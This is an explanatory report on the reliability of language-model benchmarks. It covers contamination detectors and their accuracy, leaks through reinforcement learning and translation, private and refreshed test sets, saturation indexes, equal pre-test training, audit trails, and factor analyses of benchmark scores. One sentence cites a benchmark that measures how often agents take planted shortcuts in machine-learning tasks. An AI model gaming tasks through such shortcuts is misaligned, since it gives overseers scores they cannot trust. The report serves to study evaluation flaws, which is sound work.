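- **CoDeC** places another item from the same dataset before each item. With new data this usually improves the model's predictions, because the extra item reveals the format. If the predictions get worse for more than 80% of the items, the method reports contamination.

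The first task used Pythia models, whose training data is public, and 2,000 documents from each of four parts of that data. In the second, the detectors had to identify which benchmarks OLMo 2 had trained on. The third used medical and Polish models. The published results add up to the following numbers of correct verdicts.

| Method | Pythia | OLMo 2 | Medical and Polish models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
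| LLM Dataset Inference | 28 of 32 | 12 of 18 | 65 of 94 | 105 of 144 (73%) |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 12 of 32 | 13 of 15 | not tested | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| CoDeC | 16 of 32 | 9 of 18 | 46 of 94 | 71 of 144 (49%) |

Overall, 201 of 335 verdicts (60%) were correct. The detectors did worse on OLMo 2 than their accuracy suggests, because "not trained" was the right verdict in 15 of the 18 cases (three model sizes, each with six sets of questions). OLMo 2's developers had trained it on the GSM8K training questions, but not on the GSM8K test questions or any questions from MMLU or the reading test DROP. A detector that always answered "not trained" would have beaten LLM Dataset Inference and CoDeC. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference found only one of the three cases in which the model had been trained on the questions.

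LLM Dataset Inference correctly flagged the GSM8K training questions for all three sizes of OLMo 2, but it also flagged those of MMLU and DROP. The method compares the training questions with a set the model has not seen, and for each benchmark that set was the test questions. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the two sets differ in style or difficulty, and that this difference, rather than exposure, led to the MMLU and DROP flags.

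Post-Hoc Dataset Inference had too little text to learn from in the Pythia task, so its artificial documents were easy to tell from real ones. With nearly all the available text, it got 23 of 32 cases right instead of 12. CoDeC reported contamination for every set in the Pythia task, whether or not the model had trained on it. It can broadly distinguish familiar sources from unfamiliar ones, but not a benchmark's training questions from its test questions. Researchers still rely on CoDeC, and *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) used it in October 2026 to check its own datasets.

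Zarzecki and colleagues ran the detectors with standard settings, and careful tuning might improve the results. But an outside auditor would have trouble tuning a detector for a model whose training data is unknown.

### Reinforcement learning and translation

Many current models are trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and a program rewards correct answers. This does not directly train the model to predict the text of a question, so it leaves less evidence for detection methods based on token probabilities. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten detectors in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*. They found that the detectors generally weakened after reinforcement learning, and that most performed close to chance when the contamination came at the end of training.

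Leaks can also occur during reinforcement learning itself. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that existing detectors performed close to random guessing in this case too, and introduces a method that improves the AUC by up to 30%.

Translation causes a similar problem. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) trained four small models on English material, with and without Arabic translations of the MMLU test questions, then tested the models on the original English questions.

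| Model | Without translations | With all translations |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2% | 43.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0% | 28.4% |

All four scores rose, but Min-K%++ had an AUC of 33% to 44% on the English questions, below the 50% expected from guessing. The models trained on translations also had more training in total, which may explain part of the rise. Gemma started below the 25% that random guessing would give, so it may simply have become better at answering multiple-choice questions.

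Abbas and colleagues suggest asking each question in English, Arabic and French and measuring how often the model gives the same answer in all three. For Gemma, this rate rose from 27% to 85% with exposure. For Mistral, whose score rose most, it rose only from 24% to 31%. A model that understands all three languages well would also answer consistently, so consistency is another sign that can raise suspicion of contamination but not prove it.

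### Probing a model's internal activity

An auditor with a copy of the model can also examine its internal activity, the numbers that each layer computes as the model reads a text. The auditor trains a simple program, called a probe, to distinguish the activity for suspected questions from the activity for questions the model has not seen. If the probe can do this, the model may be processing familiar questions differently.

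But the probe will use any difference between the two sets, including topic and style. Braun describes an earlier probe that reached an AUC of 69.8% on WikiMIA, where the texts differ by date. It reached only 54.0% and 51.9% on models that Oren and colleagues had deliberately contaminated, where the exposed and unexposed questions came from the same dataset.

Braun therefore added several controls. The auditor gives the probe only the model's activity from before the answer appears, since otherwise the probe might detect that the model knows the answer for whatever reason. The auditor also splits the unseen questions into two groups and probes for a difference between them. Any such difference can't come from exposure, so the auditor subtracts it from the main result. Finally, the auditor shuffles the labels "suspected" and "unseen" many times to measure how large a difference arises by chance.

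One test's p-value rose from 0.0075, which looks like strong evidence of exposure, to 0.0745 once Braun accounted for uncertainty in the correction from the two unseen groups. With proper controls, the probe avoided false alarms, but none of the tests showed contamination, even on models that had certainly trained on the questions.

Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, report better results for detecting contamination during reinforcement learning. Their method combines several measurements of a model's internal activity across layers and outperformed detectors that use only the model's outputs.

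### Proof of exposure and proof of absence

Three kinds of result can come close to proving exposure: a match in the training data that includes the question and its answer, a very low p-value from the order test on a benchmark whose order is truly random, and the recitation of long, arbitrary details. LLM Dataset Inference could provide similarly strong evidence if the auditor had unseen questions that differed from the suspected ones only by chance, such as a random half of the benchmark that its designers had set aside. A positive result from any of the other methods can justify a closer look, but it also has plausible explanations other than exposure.

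A negative result is harder to interpret. Suppose half of all models have trained on a benchmark, and a detector catches 60% of them and never raises a false alarm. Of 100 models, it would flag 30 and pass 70, but 20 of those 70 would be contaminated. A pass would lower the probability of contamination only from 50% to 29%. In practice, nobody knows the detection rate for a secret training process, so an auditor can't do this calculation.

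Even several detectors used together can miss contamination, because they tend to miss the same things, such as translations of the test. A complete search of the training data can still miss indirect leaks, and no examination before a test can show whether a model will look up answers during it. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that open records of the training data are still the most reliable basis for trusting a score, with statistical detectors as additional evidence.

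## Do private, refreshed or equalised tests fix the problem?

Because detection is unreliable, many benchmark designers try to prevent leaks by keeping the questions private or replacing them regularly. Some researchers assume that every model has prepared for the test to some degree, and give all of them the same practice before scoring.

### Private test sets

A private test set blocks the most direct leak, because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen. How long this protection lasts depends on who holds the questions and how the questions reach the model.

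Closed models such as Claude and GPT run on their developers' servers, so an independent tester has to send every question to the company that wants a high score. This doesn't help the first model tested, but the developer could save the questions, have experts answer them, and train its next model on both. A contract can forbid this, but the tester has no practical way to check. The problem doesn't arise with open-weight models, which testers can run on their own computers.

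Even a tester who reveals only scores gives away some information. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which measures how often agents take shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks, lists repeated queries of the same hidden test as a separate kind of leak. A developer that submits many versions of a model and keeps the highest scorer benefits from luck, as with private variants on Chatbot Arena, and also fits the model slightly to questions that nobody at the company has read. Testers can limit this by restricting the number of submissions.

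Sometimes the developer itself holds the questions, which keeps them from everyone except the party with the most to gain from a high score. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5, which reports that the model scored 73.1% on a benchmark called "Expert-SWE (Internal)", against 68.5% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI published no scores for other companies' models and did not explain how it chose or checked the tasks. Anthropic and Cursor, a company that makes coding software, have also announced scores on their own internal tests.

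Privacy also stops outsiders from finding mistakes. OpenAI could read SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks, so it could estimate that about 30% of them were broken. The benchmark's other 1,134 tasks may well have similar flaws, but they are private, so outsiders can't check. One compromise is to publish a random sample of the questions and keep the rest private. Outsiders can then check the sample for errors, and a model that does much better on the sample than on the rest has probably seen the published questions.

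### Refreshed tests

A refreshed test replaces its questions often enough that the newest ones are too recent to be in a model's training data. LiveBench updates its questions regularly. LiveCodeBench collects dated programming problems, so a tester can use only those published after a model's training ended. The questions don't have to stay secret for long, and outsiders can inspect them. The protection is temporary, though, and an agent with web access may find the answers as soon as someone posts them.

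The main drawback is that scores from different editions are hard to compare. Suppose model A scores 60% on the spring edition and a newer model B scores 64% on the fall edition. B looks 4 points better, but if the tester also runs A on the fall edition and A scores 66%, the fall questions were easier and B is 2 points behind. This check works only while A is still available. Comparing the first edition with the tenth takes a chain of nine such checks, and if each has an independent error of 1.5 points, the total error is about 4.5 points.

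Designers could instead keep some old questions in every edition to measure the change in difficulty, but old questions are the most likely to have leaked. If newer models have memorized them, the new questions will look harder than they are, and correcting for difficulty will raise newer models' scores too much.

New editions also tend to be small. The AIME mathematics competition provides only 30 new problems a year. A score of 80% on 30 problems has a standard error of about 7 points, so a gap of several points between two models may be due to chance.

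A more ambitious design, the dynamic benchmark, alternates between training models and collecting questions that the current models get wrong, so the test should get harder as the models improve. Moritz Hardt's research group proved mathematically that progress can stall after a few rounds, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. That result doesn't apply directly to LiveBench or LiveCodeBench, which use recent questions rather than questions chosen because a particular model gets them wrong.

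### How many benchmarks are saturated?

Benchmarks can stop separating the best models even when they are private or refreshed. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 60 text-based benchmarks, most of them from developers' reports published between January 2022 and November 2025. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and leading scores.

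They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level that the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are alike but well below that level, they call the benchmark stagnated. To measure saturation, they compare the gap between the first and fifth models with the statistical uncertainty of that gap:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

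saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty, and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, a gap of 1.0 point. Akhtar and colleagues put the standard error at 3.38 points, so R is 1.0 / 3.38 = 0.30 and the index is 0.92.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks (48%) had high or very high saturation (an index of at least 0.7), and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9. The index treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it doesn't measure how close scores are to the maximum possible. LiveBench had an index of 0.99 although its top models scored only about 79%, a result Akhtar and colleagues describe as stagnation.

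The 48% also depends on an unusual choice in the formula. The standard error of a score normally shrinks as the number of questions, n, grows. Akhtar and colleagues replace n with its square root so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the results, which means the 500 problems in MATH-500 count as about 22. Recalculating the index with every question counted changes its value greatly for some benchmarks.

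| Benchmark | Gap between first and fifth | Published index | Index with every question counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 3.9 points | 0.77 | below 0.001 |

Neither version is clearly right, since the ordinary formula leaves out other sources of error, such as differences between test setups. Akhtar and colleagues tried both and found that the benchmarks stayed in much the same order (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category, out of five. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

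The share of benchmarks that were saturated rose from 42.9% among those less than two years old to 54.5% among those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant. In a regression with all the factors, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects. The effect of the number of questions is partly built into the index, because more questions reduce the standard error, which lowers the index.

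### Private tests and saturation

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and advise designers not to rely on private questions alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, and four picked at random would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time. So even if all four private benchmarks had been unsaturated, a simple comparison would not have met the usual 5% standard for significance. The study also used one snapshot of each leaderboard, so it didn't directly measure how fast any benchmark became saturated.

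The finding also does not show that private questions fail to prevent contamination, because a private benchmark can become saturated without a leak if the leading models all learn to do its tasks. A leak can also make a benchmark look less saturated. For example, if only one of the five leading models has seen the answers and gains 10 points, the gap between first and fifth place grows and the saturation index falls.

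The finding suggests, though from only four benchmarks, that leaked answers are not the only reason top scores converge. In slides about the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) write that private test sets stop helping once the general kind of question is known. Developers can then prepare a model for that kind of question without seeing the actual questions. The study did not test this explanation, but other researchers have measured how much such preparation raises scores.

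### Hardt's case for rankings

Moritz Hardt thinks people have focused on leaderboard scores when they should have looked at the rankings. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, accepts most of the usual complaints about benchmarks, including that they invite gaming and that scores don't carry over to the real world. In an essay on the book's argument, published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt suggests that benchmarks nevertheless helped the field advance because the order of the models is often sound even when their scores are not.

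The evidence comes from image recognition. CIFAR-10 is a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, such as frogs and trucks. Researchers found that popular models rank in largely the same order on it as on the much bigger ImageNet, and that ImageNet's order also holds on many other datasets. In a stricter test, researchers built ImageNot from noisy web data, designing it to differ from ImageNet in everything except size. They trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, and the ranking was the same. The accuracy figures differed, even between similar datasets.

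This makes sense if changing the dataset makes the task harder or easier by a similar amount for every model. If two models score 92% and 90% on one set of pictures and 81% and 79% on another, the same model is better on both, even though neither pair of scores reliably measures "vision".

Hardt extends this conclusion to language-model leaderboards only with changes. In the ImageNot experiment, every model learned from the same data. Language models learn from different and mostly secret data, so one may have trained far more than another on the kind of task in the test. Hardt compares this to a weaker student who beats a stronger one by preparing more for the exam.

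Language-model leaderboards also often combine many tasks, and under some ways of combining them, adding weak models can change which model leads. Suppose a table ranks models by their average place on three tasks. Model A beats model B on the first two tasks, and B beats A on the third, so A leads with an average place of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Now add two weak models that finish behind both on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. A drops to fourth on that task, its average place becomes 2.00, and B takes the lead. An average of raw scores doesn't have this problem, but it depends on the choice and weighting of the tests.

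### Training on the test task

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) defines "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a test's tasks during training. For example, a developer might add multiple-choice questions to the training data, or choose the mixture of web text that gives the best benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a direct method, which scores web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and keeps the top 10% of the text. These practices don't require the answers to the test questions, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider them cheating, but they make models harder to compare.

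They tested 56 models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. To compare models from before and after November 2023, they fitted the equation

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN,

where r is the score from random guessing, C is the amount of computation used in the main phase of training, and c is the point at which scores begin to rise above chance. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation.

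They then trained every model on the same practice material before testing it again. For MMLU this was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. As a check, they also trained some of the older models on this material and compared them with copies without this training, to see if they could create the same kind of lead.

| Lead, in percentage points | MMLU | GSM8K |
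|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after equal practice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with task training over those without | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after equal practice | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The newer models' lead almost disappeared, and what remained was not statistically significant. The artificial lead was similar in size and disappeared in the same way.

Newer models' lead on MMLU could also come from memorized answers, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues looked at two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag. In their standard form, these tests don't list the options for the model, and a program checks which of four possible answers the model gives the highest probability as a continuation. Newer models had no significant lead in this form. When the researchers presented the same questions as ordinary multiple choice, a lead about as large as on MMLU appeared. Memorized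 answers should have helped in both forms, so this is good evidence that practice with multiple choice mattered more than leaks.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because six hundred thousand mathematics examples probably teach some mathematics as well as the format of the test. If newer models lead because their developers taught them more mathematics, they really are better at it until someone teaches the older models too. The lead may therefore have been real, even though the experiment shows that it was easy to reproduce.

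### The same practice for every model

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) turned this correction into a general method in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They took 61 open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples each. For each benchmark, they trained a separate copy of every model on the same examples and then tested it, which required 1,464 trained copies.

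Before the practice, the benchmarks often disagreed about which models were better. On average, two benchmarks put 76% of model pairs in the same order (a Kendall's tau of 0.52). After the practice, they put 88% in the same order (a tau of 0.76). The 61 models form 1,830 pairs, so the average number of disagreements fell from about 440 to about 220. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics benchmarks, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

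The practice might have created this agreement by making the models more alike. To check this, Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts ordinary text, on text from 2025 that none of the models could have seen. For models without instruction training, perplexity before the practice predicted the rankings after it with an average tau of 0.78, which suggests the practice mostly revealed existing differences. For instruction-trained models, the average tau was only 0.51.

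The wide range of model sizes also helps explain the agreement. The smallest model had 70 million parameters and the largest 14 billion, and a model 200 times larger should score higher on almost any fair test. The results don't show that equal practice would determine the ranking of leading models with nearly equal scores.

The method is mostly unavailable for those models because it requires either the model's weights or a service that lets customers train the model, and some companies don't easily allow such training. Zhang and colleagues reply that the companies are at fault and should allow it. Many newer benchmarks also come without training examples, so a tester would have to find some elsewhere, and the choice matters. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one small model on 1,000 examples from each of several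 sources, and its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the source.

Wang and Heckel propose a version that needs only one example with a known answer. After training on it, the model attempts each test question many times, and a program rewards its most frequent answer without using the correct one. Accuracy varied by less than 1 point depending on which example was used. To check that the model was not merely adapting to particular questions, they had it practice on half of MATH-500 and tested it on the other half, and the scores were nearly the same.

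They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and several versions of it that other researchers had trained further to reason. In published results, those versions led the original by 27 points on average. After all the models had the same practice, the lead almost disappeared, although a version trained on the output of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead. The 27 points come from the original papers, so differences in test setup may account for part of the change. The practice is also a form of reinforcement learning, which is how some of the further-trained versions were made, so it may have given the original model the same improvement that the others already had.

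Testing models after equal practice measures their potential, and Zhang and colleagues say that it should complement ordinary testing. A hospital that plans to train a model on its own records should care which model will be best after that training. But someone who pays for a chatbot gets the model as it is, including any advantage from its developer's preparation, so a ranking after equal practice could lead them to the wrong product.

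### Audit trails

Ganhotra proposes changing what a leaderboard must publish rather than the tests themselves. In an article accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, Ganhotra argues for "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail should report how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the designers did to limit leaks, and how uncertain the score is. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard should also score those separately. Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks.

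In its SWE-bench audits, OpenAI announced how many tasks were flawed but did not publish its verdict on each one. With those verdicts, anyone could have recalculated every model's score on the sound tasks. Information about the systems being ranked is also missing. Martinez and Franch (2025), in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, examined 147 entries and found that the design and origin of many were unclear, because the leaderboards did not require detailed documentation.

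An audit trail can't prevent leaks, and it takes a lot of work. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, engineers alone did at least 1,430 reviews. Private benchmarks also need an arrangement such as having an outside auditor read the questions in confidence and publish only the number and type of flaws.

Documentation of leaks depends on the developers. In *Position*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report that most models have no published figures for how much of a test was in their training data. A benchmark's operator can document the tasks and the test setup, but can only repeat what the developer discloses about training.

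Ganhotra's rule, taken literally, would disqualify nearly every current leaderboard, since the audit of 41 documents found none that addressed all five routes by which answers leak. It would be more practical to start with what operators control: the verdict on each task, the complete test setup and the margin of error. These would let readers correct a score for known flaws even while the training data stays secret.

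## Do scores on different benchmarks reflect one general ability?

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. A correlation of 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order, and 0 that the rankings are unrelated. The median was still 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Composite indexes depend on this pattern, because an average of unrelated scores would describe very little. Many people go further and conclude that the models have one general ability, which the benchmarks measure in different ways.

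Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether people's test scores reflect one general ability. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on different mental tests were positively correlated, and proposed that a single variable, g or general intelligence, explains this. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) separates two claims that go by that name. The statistical claim is that one number summarizes most of the differences in test scores. This can be true even if the causal claim, that people or models have a single capacity that produces those scores, is false.

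### How factor analysis works

Suppose five models take three tests, with these invented results.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 55% | 90% |
| B | 70% | 65% | 80% |
| C | 60% | 45% | 85% |
| D | 50% | 25% | 70% |
| E | 40% | 35% | 75% |

The correlation is 0.8 between mathematics and coding, 0.8 between mathematics and history, and 0.7 between coding and history. Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden variables, called factors, that would produce these correlations. The analyst first puts all the tests on the same footing by measuring each score in standard deviations above or below the test's average. The method then assumes that

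z_ij = λ_j1 f_i1 + λ_j2 f_i2 + … + λ_jk f_ik + e_ij,

where z_ij is the score of model i on test j. Each f is the model's level on one factor, and each λ, called a loading, is the weight of that factor in the test. The remainder, e, covers noise and anything that matters only for that test.

In a one-factor model, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.956 for mathematics and 0.837 for both coding and history reproduce the table, since 0.956 × 0.837 = 0.80 and 0.837 × 0.837 = 0.70. The square of a test's loading is the share of its variance that the factor explains, which is 91% for mathematics and 70% for both coding and history.

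This example can't show whether one factor is enough, because three adjustable loadings can easily match three correlations. With twelve tests, a single factor has only 12 loadings to match 66 correlations, so the one-factor model can fail to fit.

Principal component analysis is a similar method, but it treats all the variance in the scores as shared. Its percentages are usually shares of the total variance. Factor analysts often report shares of the common variance, the part that the factors explain, so a factor with 75% of the common variance accounts for less than 75% of the total.

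### One factor, three or eight

*AI Cartography* (2026) formally models two extreme possibilities. In one, each benchmark measures a separate, unrelated ability, an assumption the paper attributes to many leaderboards. In the other, a single general factor explains everything the benchmarks have in common. The positive correlations between scores rule out complete independence, but researchers disagree about how many factors are needed to explain the scores.

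*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes the two earliest studies of this question. In one, Burnell and colleagues (2023) analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks. They found a mean correlation of 0.56 between scores on different tasks and identified three factors, which they named comprehension, reasoning and language modeling. The sample was small, and their factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards.

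In 2024 Ilić and Gignac analyzed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of open-weight models, and found a mean correlation of 0.73 between tests. They tried to group the tests by abilities from a theory of human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but no such grouping fit the data. The statistical model they accepted had a general factor, which accounted for about 66% of the variance, and a narrower factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. According to Krakauer, they thought the general factor reflected achievement more than intelligence.

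Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports only one factor, which explains 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70% of the variance, but the data are consistent with up to three.

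Much of the disagreement comes from the rule for deciding how many factors to keep. Each factor has an eigenvalue, which measures the variance it explains in units of one test's variance. Kaiser's rule, which Maimon and colleagues used together with a target for the total variance explained, keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1. A factor must therefore explain more than 8.3% of the total variance when there are 12 tests, but only 2.3% when there are 44, so a longer list of benchmarks tends to give more factors.

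Another rule, parallel analysis, compares the eigenvalues with those of random data of the same size. It counts a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than at least 95% of the corresponding random ones. Small samples of models produce large eigenvalues by chance, so a minor ability that would be counted with thousands of models may be missed with a hundred. A count of eight factors, or of one, therefore doesn't establish how many abilities language models have.

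### Taking out model size

Larger models tend to do better on most tests, and Kearns suspected that the general factor largely reflected their size. Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles. The average rank correlation between pairs of tasks was 0.64. An ordinary factor analysis produced a dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the common variance, and model size predicted about 47% of the differences between models on that factor.

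To remove the effect of size, Kearns fitted a curve for each task that predicts a model's score from its number of parameters, then analyzed only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. For example, if models with 7 billion parameters typically score 45% on a task and one scores 52%, its difference is 7 points. The mean correlation between tasks fell by a quarter, from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains only part of the agreement. Parameter count is an incomplete measure of scale, since it leaves out how much text a model trained on.

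Kearns then built size into the factor analysis itself. In this "structured capabilities model", each ability depends partly on size:

ability of model i = w × log(number of parameters of model i) + remainder.

The abilities in turn determine the test scores through an S-shaped curve, which starts at the score from random guessing and levels off at 100%. Each ability has its own w, so some abilities can grow faster with size than others.

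In this version, no factor dominated. The three largest accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. Kearns interprets them as simple counting and parsing, sensitivity to meaning (such as detecting sarcasm), and keeping track of several steps. Kearns concludes that the general factor was illusory and is best explained as a proxy for scale.

The results don't support such a strong conclusion. A version with the S-shaped curve but without model size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve, not the adjustment for size, must have broken up the dominant factor. The evidence from prediction is also weak. Kearns hid one task at a time and used the lower-scoring 80% of models to predict the scores of the rest. The structured model had a lower average error than a method based on principal components (1.16 against 1.47) and did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference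 was not statistically significant.

### Taking out the release date

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, adjusted for release date instead of parameter count because developers of the leading models rarely publish the latter. The data came from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, which on July 6, 2026 listed 548 configurations, each a model at a particular effort setting. Of these, 421 had enough scores to include, but the main results use only the 96 that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

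Four of the benchmarks (GDPval, Terminal-Bench v2.1, τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking) are "economic", meaning they imitate paid work or office tasks with software tools. The other eight cover science, coding, long documents and following instructions. If the economic benchmarks measure something the others don't, a company that wants to automate office work should look at their scores separately.

All the benchmarks were positively correlated, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79. Parallel analysis and Kaiser's rule both supported only one factor. A single factor would account for 100% of the common variance by definition, so Zhu extracted three to measure how dominant the largest was. Their squared loadings added up to 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32, so the largest accounted for 74.5% of the common variance (7.79 / 10.45).

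Release date accounted for about half of the variation between models on this factor (R² = 0.505). Zhu then fitted a straight line between date and score for each benchmark and repeated the analysis on the differences from that line. The share of the largest factor fell from 74.5% to 59.6%.

That drop of 14.9 points has a 95% interval from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no drop or with one more than twice as large. Zhu had set a threshold of 15 points in advance and reports the result as a narrow miss. The result also depends heavily on the sample. With only one configuration per model (89 models), the share started at 90.2% and dropped by 24.1 points. The finding that one factor dominates is solid, but how much of that dominance is due to release date remains very uncertain.

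### Is economic ability separate?

Zhu tested in two ways whether the economic benchmarks measure something distinct. In the structural test, parallel analysis again supported only one factor after the adjustment for date, so these benchmarks did not form a factor of their own.

When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one. That factor is not specifically economic, though, because a test of hard coding tasks (loading 0.82) and a test of broad knowledge (0.69) also loaded mainly on it, and both had higher loadings than two of the economic benchmarks.

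In the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. One method used only a model's average on the eleven. The other used three factors, which Zhu recalculated without the models whose scores were to be predicted. Factors could help when two models have the same average but different strengths, such as when one is strong on agent tasks and weak on knowledge questions and the other is the reverse. The first method makes the same prediction for both models, but the second can make different predictions because their factor scores differ.

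The average alone explained 77.1% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 80.8%. Using three factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (interval 0.019 to 0.055), with each benchmark scaled to have a variance of 1. Predictions improved on all four economic benchmarks, though the improvement on τ²-Bench could be due to chance.

The tests can disagree because a pattern too small to count as a factor can still make predictions slightly better. With 96 models, a second factor needed an eigenvalue of at least 1.57 to pass parallel analysis, and the observed value before the date adjustment was 0.91. The same three factors also improved predictions for the non-economic benchmarks, by 0.048 on average. The scores therefore contain more information than a single average captures, but that extra information is not specific to economic work.

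The result also depends on the method used to turn the factors into predictions.

| Prediction method | Reduction in error from using three factors |
|---|---|
| Ridge regression (linear) | 0.037 |
| Elastic net (linear) | 0.036 |
| Gradient boosting (trees) | −0.18 |
| Random forest (trees) | −0.23 |

A linear method gives each factor a fixed weight. A tree-based method divides the models into groups, such as those above and below some level on a factor, and uses each group's mean as its prediction. With fewer than 80 models to learn from in each round, adding factors creates more ways to form groups that fit by chance. The tree-based methods also did worse than ridge regression when the average was their only input. That makes the linear results more believable, but Zhu's plan had not specified a method in advance, so the evidence for several factors is weaker than the narrow interval suggests.

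Zhu turns the two tests into a protocol for anyone who creates a new benchmark:

1. Adjust all the scores for release date, then check whether the new benchmark separates from the general factor.
2. Hide the new benchmark and check whether several factors from the others predict it better than a single average does.

A benchmark that passes both tests adds something distinct. One that passes only the predictive test shares a finer pattern with existing benchmarks. If a benchmark passes neither, Zhu concludes that it measures the general trend of progress again. That conclusion could be wrong if the benchmark involves an ability that no existing benchmark does, because no combination of the existing benchmarks' factors would predict it well. Zhu acknowledges that such a benchmark needs to be compared with something outside the leaderboard.

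### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

The simplest composite index is a weighted average, like Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. It works best when every model has taken the same tests, which is rarely true of models released years apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed a method that can combine incomplete results. It gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, and assumes that

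score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point.

The table applies this formula to three of the capabilities that Ho and colleagues estimated and to two invented benchmarks, both with a slope of 4.

| Model | Capability | Score on a hard benchmark (D = 2.2) | Score on an easy benchmark (D = 1.0) |
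|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 15% | 96% |
| o3 (high effort) | 2.51 | 78% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 2.65 | 86% | 99.9% |

GPT-5 scores 71 points higher than GPT-4o on the hard benchmark and about 4 points higher on the easy one, although the difference in capability is the same.

Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes from 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. They used a program to find the values that came closest to reproducing these scores. Two models can be compared even if they have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on. Epoch AI uses the same method, with different units, for its regularly updated Epoch Capabilities Index.

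The scale's zero point and units are arbitrary. Adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty would not change any predicted score, so Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The capability estimates of 2.65 for GPT-5 and 1.77 for GPT-4o therefore don't mean that GPT-5 is about 1.5 times as capable.

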